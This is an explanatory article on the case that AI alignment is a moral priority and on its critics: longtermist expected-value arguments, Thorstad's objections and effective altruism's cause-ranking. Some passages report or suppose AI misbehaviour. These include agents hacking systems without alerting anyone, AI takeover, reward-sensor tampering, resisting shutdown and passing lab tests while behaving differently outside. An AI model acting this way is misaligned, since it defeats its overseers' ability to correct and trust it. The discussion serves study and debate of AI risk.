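# AI alignment as a moral priority: the arguments and the critics

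## The claim that alignment is a moral priority, and who makes it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Since the early 2000s, a growing group of philosophers, donors, researchers and company founders has argued that this work is among the most important moral tasks of our time, because a capable enough system with the wrong goals could do irreparable damage. Other researchers, philosophers and politicians reject the argument, or accept it but distrust the people who make it. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views, according to an AFP explainer carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

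In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) illustrated the technical problem with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory keeps making bottles after customers have stopped buying them, and the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machinery worked as programmed, but the owner wanted a profitable business and had given it a target that usually, but not always, goes along with profit.

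Fixing the program would align the factory with its owner, but the factory might still underpay its packers or pollute the river if the owner doesn't mind. The word "alignment" doesn't specify whose intentions count. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, uses a looser definition, behaviour that reflects "human values", which leaves the same question open.

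Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI. The field's scope is disputed. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the label for catastrophes that future systems might cause. Where the boundary is drawn affects which research gets priority and whom governments consult as experts.

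Much of the work left at the margin is called AI ethics, which covers research on bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of systems already in use. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) showed how far the two ideas of safety can differ. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights classed discrimination as a safety failure. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly meant to stop AI models from causing mass casualties or huge financial damage, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

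### The argument in six steps

Parts of the argument are nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (included in the timeline of such ideas in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

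Advocates today seldom write out the whole argument in one place, and they lean on different parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Very capable AI may come soon.
2. People may not be able to control it.
3. If they cannot, the loss would be vast or irreversible.
4. Work done now can lower the risk.
5. Few people are doing that work.
6. So the work deserves priority over most other uses of the same time and money.

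Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are factual, though not necessarily easy to check. Premise 3 is partly factual and partly moral. The conclusion is moral, and it depends on an unstated moral principle that people ought to put their effort where it prevents the most harm.

**Premise 1** is a forecast about two kinds of AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ, and superintelligence would far exceed them in nearly every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who expect such systems soonest. He co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), which describes how superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. According to Texas Public Radio, researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology" reject both this scenario and utopian ones.

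Most of the technical argument concerns **Premise 2**. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual reasoning. As AI systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, able to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to accumulate them, harming people if necessary. Two known faults in machine learning suggest that developers may not be able to give a system the right goal to begin with. Developers can reward the wrong thing, as the factory owner did. They can also reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned something else. For example, a program that practises on video-game levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and ignore the coin once somebody moves it.

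Wiener added that even if operators can switch a machine off, one that works much faster than they do may finish the damage before they know they should. He cited checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone. That is good evidence that developers can lose control of their current agents. The argument, however, depends on a loss of control that people cannot reverse, and reasonable people differ on how strongly the incident supports the claim that this could happen.

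**Premise 3** depends partly on philosophy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Whether AI could cause either is a factual question, but how bad that would be is a philosophical one. Almost everyone agrees that the death of all living people would be a moral catastrophe, but people disagree about whether the loss also includes those who would then never be born. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so those missing lives don't add to the loss. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, generally do count them, and Nick Bostrom's estimates of the size of the future are enormous because they include them. Strong longtermism goes further and makes the long-term future the overriding priority. But someone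 can accept the six steps without being a longtermist. If she expects a substantial chance of catastrophe within her own lifetime, she can base the case on the people already alive.

**Premise 4** is awkward because the work has to succeed before the event it guards against. Wiener saw this difficulty in automated war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Designers would have to use war games instead, and if the rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

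Alignment researchers face the same shortage of trial runs, and sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one answer, an experimental design called "sandwiching". The experimenters choose a task at which the model is better than its human supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries a new method of getting good behaviour from the model, such as watching two copies of it debate an answer, and the expert then marks the result. A method that works here may also work where the model outclasses every expert, but researchers can only hope so, because no expert could mark the result.

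Premise 5 matters because people who enter a field early usually achieve more than those who join once it is crowded, and because neglect is one of the tests effective altruists use to rank causes. The premise becomes less true as its advocates succeed, since each new grant and laboratory team makes the field slightly less neglected.

The first two premises are about what may happen, so the strength of the argument depends partly on how likely those events are. Advocates usually reason by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To use invented figures, someone who sees a 1 in 2 chance that very capable AI comes soon, and a 1 in 10 chance that people then fail to control it, puts the probability of disaster at 1 in 20. Someone who puts those chances at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 gets 1 in 1,000. Neither denies a premise, but they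 could reasonably disagree about priority, especially if they also disagree about how to value the loss.

### Who makes the claim

An overlapping network of movements, donors and organisations promotes work on AI safety, and outsiders sort its members in different ways. Texas Public Radio lists the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, while AFP's explainer in The Standard is closer to the history in putting him at the centre of a neighbouring movement, the rationalists.

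The rationalist community formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning between 2006 and 2009, and opened the forum LessWrong in February 2009. By then he was warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

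Existential risk became an academic subject at Oxford. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Its researchers included the philosopher Toby Ord, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its moral starting point is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that someone who would ruin his clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers far away. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by results. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement took its present name in 2011. Ord and MacAskill coined "longtermism" around 2017, and AI became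 more central to the movement as that idea took hold.

The AI companies belong on the list because some of their founders also made the argument. Elon Musk helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against what he saw as the threat from AI. Anthropic's co-founders include the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, but he has connections to the movement. Karnofsky was once his roommate, is now married to Daniela and works at Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement who was later convicted of fraud, was an early investor in the company. The denial and the connections are both true, but people on each side of the argument tend to mention only one of them.

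Many of the critics come from AI ethics. Its best-known figure, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Researchers in this field point to facial recognition and hiring software that can reproduce existing prejudice, to the treatment of workers, and to mass surveillance. Wang sums up their complaint as "safety for whom?" Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, took their side at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, when she asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes doesn't also face an existential threat.

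### Three kinds of objection

Critics often combine several complaints, so a reply to one looks like an evasion of the rest. It helps to distinguish three complaints.

Some critics think the argument for treating alignment as a moral priority fails. They deny one of its premises, consider a premise too improbable to support the conclusion, or reject the moral principle the argument relies on. These critics include people who think AGI is a distant prospect and philosophers who refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes. Technical evidence and philosophical argument can settle these disagreements, if anything can.

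A critic may grant that the danger from misaligned AI is real and still hold that other moral claims come first, such as those of people whom AI systems harm today. Showing that alignment matters doesn't answer this objection. An advocate has to show that it matters more than the alternative, or that the two don't compete for the same money and attention.

**The influence is harmful.** This complaint concerns whom believers in the argument fund, which companies they start, and what they ask of governments. Trump administration officials took it up in 2026, setting "Americanism" against effective altruism. The relevant evidence is what believers have done and what effects it has had. Whether the argument is sound is a separate question, since bad conduct by believers would not make a premise false and would not be excused by a sound argument.

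The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction falls under both of the last two. It can mean that present harms deserve more attention than extinction does, or that companies benefit when the public looks away from what they are doing now.

People can hold one of these objections and reject the others, and some of the movement's own members do. In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, and in early 2023 it decided to close the office. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone explained why in *Shutting down the Lightcone offices* (2023). Habryka thought AI might well kill everyone and wanted people to work on preventing that, but he had come to suspect that the movement was making things worse. He thought alignment ideas, and the communities around them, had played "a pretty substantial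 role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably brought dangerous AI closer.

Estimates of the speed-up were guesses. One reader put it at around five years, and Habryka gave only about a 3% chance that it exceeded a decade. Another reader disagreed with the whole verdict and thought the movement's effect had been strongly positive. That reader had also become far less worried about AI, lowering their estimate of the chance of doom from 80% to between 1% and 10%.

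## Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

The largest numbers behind premise 3, the claim that losing control of AI would be a vast or irreversible loss, come from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper that hardly mentions AI. Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars, and how many potential lives are lost with each moment of delay.

He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, which has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With very advanced technology, a planet-sized computer drawing on a single star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain, on typical estimates, performs 10¹⁷ a second or fewer. If a simulated brain has experiences as a person does, which Bostrom assumes, the sum is short:

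10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per mind = 10³⁸ minds

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around an average star. That gives 10²³ people and a loss of more than 10 trillion lives per second. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand trillion, but his argument depends only on both being enormous.

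Unlived lives count as lost value only under some moral assumptions. The lives must be worth living. The value of a good life must also not depend on how many other people exist, or on when it is lived. Bostrom thinks his conclusion still follows if these last two assumptions hold only in part.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would add more than 10 trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of what humanity could have, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the usable future is a little over a billion years long, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or more than 10 million years. With the same figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. He concludes that,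 for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

### From the stars to AI

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on space travel. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That is ten million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The paper turns this into a rule called "maxipok" (maximise the probability of an OK outcome), where an OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The calculation assumes that humanity will survive for the full billion years if it avoids this one catastrophe.

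Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved AI to the centre of this reasoning. The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) summarise the worry in *The case for strong longtermism*. A machine that had gone through Good's intelligence explosion could take over the world for its resources, killing or permanently suppressing people, and then settle the stars in pursuit of its goal. In Bostrom's toy example, the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If such a machine filled the supercluster with paperclips, the 10³⁸ lives would be lost just as they would if an asteroid killed everyone and left the supercluster empty. This is why the stakes that Bostrom calculated in 2003 came to be applied to alignment.

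### The case for strong longtermism

MacAskill's book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defends the moderate form of longtermism, on the grounds that future people count, that there could be very many of them, and that we can make their lives better. The 2021 paper goes further. Its argument runs roughly as follows, with "the far future" meaning everything from about a century from now:

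1. In expectation, the future contains a vast number of beings whose lives matter morally.
2. Some actions available today have a real chance of making that future better for as long as it lasts.
3. With so many lives at stake, the best of these actions have expected benefits many times larger than anything people can do for the near future.
4. This is true of the most important decisions people now face, namely how a society or a donor spends money and which career someone chooses.
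5. So in those decisions the best options are the ones that are best, or nearly best, for the far future, and most of the good they do lies there.

For premise 1, Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They also make the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for readers who doubt that space settlement or digital minds will happen. The lowest figure is based on humanity lasting a million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with 10 billion people in each century.

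Defenders of premise 2 argue that some conditions last almost indefinitely once the world enters them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence could be another. An action that changes the odds of entering such a condition therefore has lasting effects. This is their reply to the natural suspicion that the effects of any action fade with time.

Premise 3 compares prices. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what $100 achieves elsewhere, in expected lives.

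| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only cause that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figure starts from a sky survey with a known budget and yield. For AI, the two philosophers assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, below the 1–10% that experts tend to give. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, and they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates. If the true share prevented were a ten-thousandth of that, AI spending would fall below bednets in the last column.

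The conclusion so far concerns what would be best, and people aren't always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a moral premise that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act breaks no serious moral constraint. They deny that this permits atrocities for the sake of the future, and give the example of France, which they say could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

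### Why a higher risk can weaken the case

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher Thorstad argues that an estimate this high weakens the case for prevention rather than strengthens it. He grants proponents of prevention their use of expected value and their concern for future people, and objects only to their assumptions about risk after this century.

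His starting point is a model that he takes from Ord. Let every century of human existence be worth v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

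fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how large the risk is. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the cut takes this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is two percentage points of 5v, or 0.1v. With r = 0.002, survival is worth 500v, but the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.02 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less because the expected future is shorter.

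The pessimist's case is even weaker if the cut is measured in percentage points, which may be the better measure because halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. *High risk, low reward* also gives results under more generous assumptions. At a risk of 20%, the 10% cut gains 4.5v if the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. If value doesn't grow but the cut applies to every century from now on, it gains only five-ninths of v.

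At 10 billion lives a century, a tenth of v is still a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be well worth paying for, and denies only that its value must be astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. In Thorstad's model, with a risk of 20% a century, that spending saves about 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. AI safety is still more cost-effective than bednets, but by a factor of two instead of the 40 trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, and a modest error in their guess would put bednets ahead.

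Even their cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives doesn't fit with a high constant risk of extinction. For humanity to last 10,000 centuries on average, the risk has to be around 0.01% per century. At 20% per century, humanity would last about four centuries on average.

### A short danger and a lasting safety

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% a century afterwards, surviving this century is worth 10,000v, and cutting this century's risk by the same two percentage points gains 200v. Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. The next table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk stays at 20% a century for different lengths of time. The one-century column follows from his formula, and the other columns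 are his own figures.

| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

So anyone who thinks the risk is currently high needs both a short dangerous period and a very low risk after it to reach Bostrom's conclusion. With only one of the two, the gain is at most a few centuries' worth of human life. If later centuries are also more valuable than this one, for example because people have settled other planets, 200v becomes much larger and Bostrom's conclusion could again follow.

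Sagan and Ord blame the danger on technology that has grown faster than our wisdom, and Ord hopes it will end as humanity as a whole matures, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad asks how much safer this would make us. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If the government of one of these countries acted for all humanity instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. But the fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

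Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason in 2020. As societies get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the risk, while most pessimists fear new technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. His result also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost of safety to the others.

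Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is partly why Elon Musk favours it. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his one in six estimate for total existential risk. A superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

The remaining reason matters most for alignment, but Thorstad leaves it aside as too large a subject for his paper. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that AI itself ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If that is right, aligning the first superintelligence could end the dangerous period within decades. But such an entity would need the power to stop anyone, anywhere, from causing a catastrophe, and would need to keep that power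 more or less for ever. Greaves and MacAskill describe nearly the same arrangement as a disaster, in which an authoritarian state builds superintelligence first and its leader's ideology prevails for as long as civilisation lasts. The whole future would then depend on the earlier question of whose intentions the AI is aligned with.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks that, given how little we know, it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This reply is better than it may look, because nobody can think a billion-year future reasonably likely without also thinking it reasonably likely that the risk will fall to almost nothing. Such a fall doesn't have to be probable to matter. Someone who gives a 1 in 10 chance to the 200v case, and otherwise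 expects constant risk, should value the cut at about 20v. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the value is about 0.3v, and Thorstad is roughly right. His objection therefore works best against people who are nearly certain that lasting safety isn't coming. The same reply suggests that extinction risk may be much lower than is often assumed, which raises the value of removing any particular threat. But an advocate who says this can't also say that we live in an exceptionally dangerous century.

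Thorstad (2024) later argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting several common errors in these calculations brings their results well below the leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the moral case altogether.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Greaves and MacAskill identify the weakest points in their case: the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of the far future, and the worry that relying on expected value is too "fanatical" when probabilities are tiny. Other objections do not concern the calculations. The philosopher Alice Crary objects to the institutions that grew up around effective altruism, and some writers trace longtermism to eugenics.

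The charge of fanaticism is easiest to see in an example from their paper. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people you could have saved will die. Many people who otherwise accept expected value would refuse the gamble.

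Some defenders of longtermism accept this kind of gamble openly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that even a 1 in 10¹⁶ credence in a future of 10⁵⁶ people yields 10⁴⁰ expected people, so there is little point in arguing over the size of the future. A critique, *against longtermism*, objects to this reasoning because, by "fiddling with the numbers", one could use it to take money away from any charitable cause.

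The standard reply is that the alternatives are worse. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of bets in which the first gives a modest benefit for certain, and each later bet is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but offers a far larger benefit. Someone who always swaps for the next bet ends up with an almost hopeless chance at an enormous benefit, while someone who stops must at some point refuse a tiny drop in the odds no matter how much larger the benefit becomes. Both options are uncomfortable, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that research on the question is at an early stage.

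They also deny that the probabilities are very small. By their figures, spending $1 billion gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million without being thought fanatical. This is a good answer for a government or a very large foundation. It is weaker for a person with $10,000 to give, whose share of that chance is one in ten billion, and weaker still for anyone whose conclusion depends on the 10²⁴ estimate.

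### People who will never exist

Almost all the lives in these sums belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Beckstead says in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the importance of preventing extinction is "highly sensitive" to whether it matters that people exist in the future. On a person-affecting view, it mostly doesn't matter, because never being born leaves nobody worse off.

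Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that if only existing people count, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would no longer automatically take priority. He added that if technology might let existing people live long enough to enjoy the settled universe, they have an astronomical amount to gain, but only if the technology arrives before they die, so delay becomes harmful again. Bostrom has returned to this trade-off in later work on when to build superintelligence.

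If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures imply that spending $1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation. That is $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. But their 0.1% chance of catastrophe was meant to be conservative. At 1%, the bottom of the expert range, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, which is less than with bednets. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore still put alignment first, but they have to believe that the danger is considerable and that the spending would reduce it.

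Greaves and MacAskill instead reply that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid, might leave the future full of beings, most of them perhaps artificial. Preventing the takeover would then improve lives that will exist in any case, which most person-affecting views count as a benefit. This reply works only if the machines can be well or badly off. If they feel nothing and no people remain, the takeover amounts to extinction, and the original disagreement still applies.

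On a stricter person-affecting view, different actions today lead to different people being born, so none of those people is better or worse off because of what we did. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also weaken the case for acting on climate change, which governments clearly ought to do. Climate policy also changes who will be born, and most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who don't yet exist.

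### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Nobody knows what the world will be like in a thousand years, and even a shopping trip sets off a long chain of accidents that changes who meets whom and who is born. Greaves and MacAskill think these accidental effects cancel out, because we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. *On the Prospects of Longtermism* doubts this, arguing that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects will tend to be harmful.

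A more serious worry is that people who deliberately try to improve the far future may choose the wrong way to do it. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. The best thing those longtermists could have done for us was probably to hasten the scientific revolution, but that idea wasn't available to them, and they might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on the evidence they have, and can assign some probability to possibilities they haven't thought of. In response to the concern that their own probabilities are arbitrary, they work out which estimates would make spending on AI safety do less good than spending on bednets. One such combination is 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it.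 They consider that combination unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious.

Those numbers all assume that safety work either helps or does nothing. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think such work as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is plausible for research in general but harder to establish for a particular project. Alignment ideas may have backfired by helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Oliver Habryka suspects. In Thorstad's formula, a project that brings dangerous AI closer has a negative f. Under the assumptions that make a 10% cut in this century's risk worth 200v, a 10% increase is worth −200v.

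## How effective altruism chose AI as a cause

Effective altruists compare causes by importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), neglectedness (how little money and labour already goes into it) and tractability (how much of the problem extra resources would solve). Donors need to consider all three because a huge problem may already have plenty of funding or may be impossible to solve. The three criteria correspond roughly to premises 3, 5 and 4 of the six-step argument for alignment.

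Holden Karnofsky developed the test at GiveWell around 2013, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *ITN framework* (2022). Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, adopted his version. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 critique, writes it out as three fractions:

Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

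Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When a donor multiplies the three fractions, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The last fraction is larger for small fields, because an extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million but adds only 0.1% to one that has $1 billion.

### An example with invented numbers

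Suppose a donor is choosing whether to spend $1 million on fighting malaria or on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. All the figures are invented. Eliminating malaria would save 10 million lives, and the world already spends $5 billion on it. An AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, so removing the risk would save 80 million lives in expectation, and the world already spends $500 million on that. The donor guesses that 1% more spending would solve 0.1% of the malaria problem but only 0.01% of the AI problem.

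| | Malaria | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more spending | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| % more spending per extra $1 million | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million | 200 | 1,600 |

The donor's $1 million saves eight times as many lives if spent on AI as on malaria, even though AI is ten times less tractable. But if 1% more spending solves only 0.001% of the AI problem, the $1 million saves 160 lives there, fewer than it would save if spent on malaria. Malaria is also the better choice if the donor keeps the original guess about tractability but lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Nobody can measure either number, and well-informed people disagree about both by more than a factor of ten.

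80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores causes on a logarithmic scale, on which two points stand for a factor of ten. The charity is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold. An eightfold gap is less than two points, so by that standard the donor's options were too close to rank with confidence even before any number changed.

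The scale also contains a moral judgement, because it gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by 1% as to eliminating extreme poverty. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, takes a longtermist view of them, and invites people with other values to set their own trade-offs. A user can improve a cause's score by defining it narrowly, since "malaria" will score higher than "global health".

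Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) suggests a limit to how far the estimate of tractability could fall. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, and Kwa takes 10% per doubling as normal. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get 10% of it solved. Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve at all are easier than this. The donor's first guess about AI comes to roughly 1% per doubling, at the bottom of Kwa's range, and the pessimistic guess is well below it.

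Kwa makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation, and alignment may be one of them. A commenter on Kwa's post cites Rob Bensinger's report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising approach to the core problem. Another cites Luke Muehlhauser's remark that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. If these assessments are right, tractability could be close to zero, and work on the problem would then have little expected value despite the enormous stakes.

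Neglectedness can mislead as well. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because developing one needed billions. A field may also be neglected for a good reason. One of Kwa's readers looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause and found no organisation to give money to. MacAskill and two colleagues have since proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure that also works when extra money doesn't bring diminishing returns.

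### Karnofsky's bet

Karnofsky invented the test, and he also had more money behind him than anyone else who applied it to AI. He led Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

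Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he made the case for spending on AI as a cause and put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, and he doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would take precautions. But he thought the possible damage from accidents or misuse was so great that the cause was outstandingly important, even after a tenfold discount for the chance that transformative AI would not arrive in that time.

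On neglectedness, he found that few people in the large and growing field of AI research were working on the risks. Most organisations working on them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. The only comparably large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who by then was concentrating on OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether the cause was tractable, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and researchers in 2016 might be studying the wrong kind of machine. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year estimate and partly because machine-learning researchers had shown him problems they could start on. One was that a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then avoid being switched off. It might do this only after leaving the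 laboratory, so it could pass every test there.

Karnofsky's second answer was that even if the research came to nothing, grants and fellowships would increase the number of people with the right training, who might be useful later. This reasoning, which underlies field-building, is hard to prove wrong because a funder can count a larger field as progress whatever the field discovers. Karnofsky added, however, that it would work best if the people he funded were doing good research.

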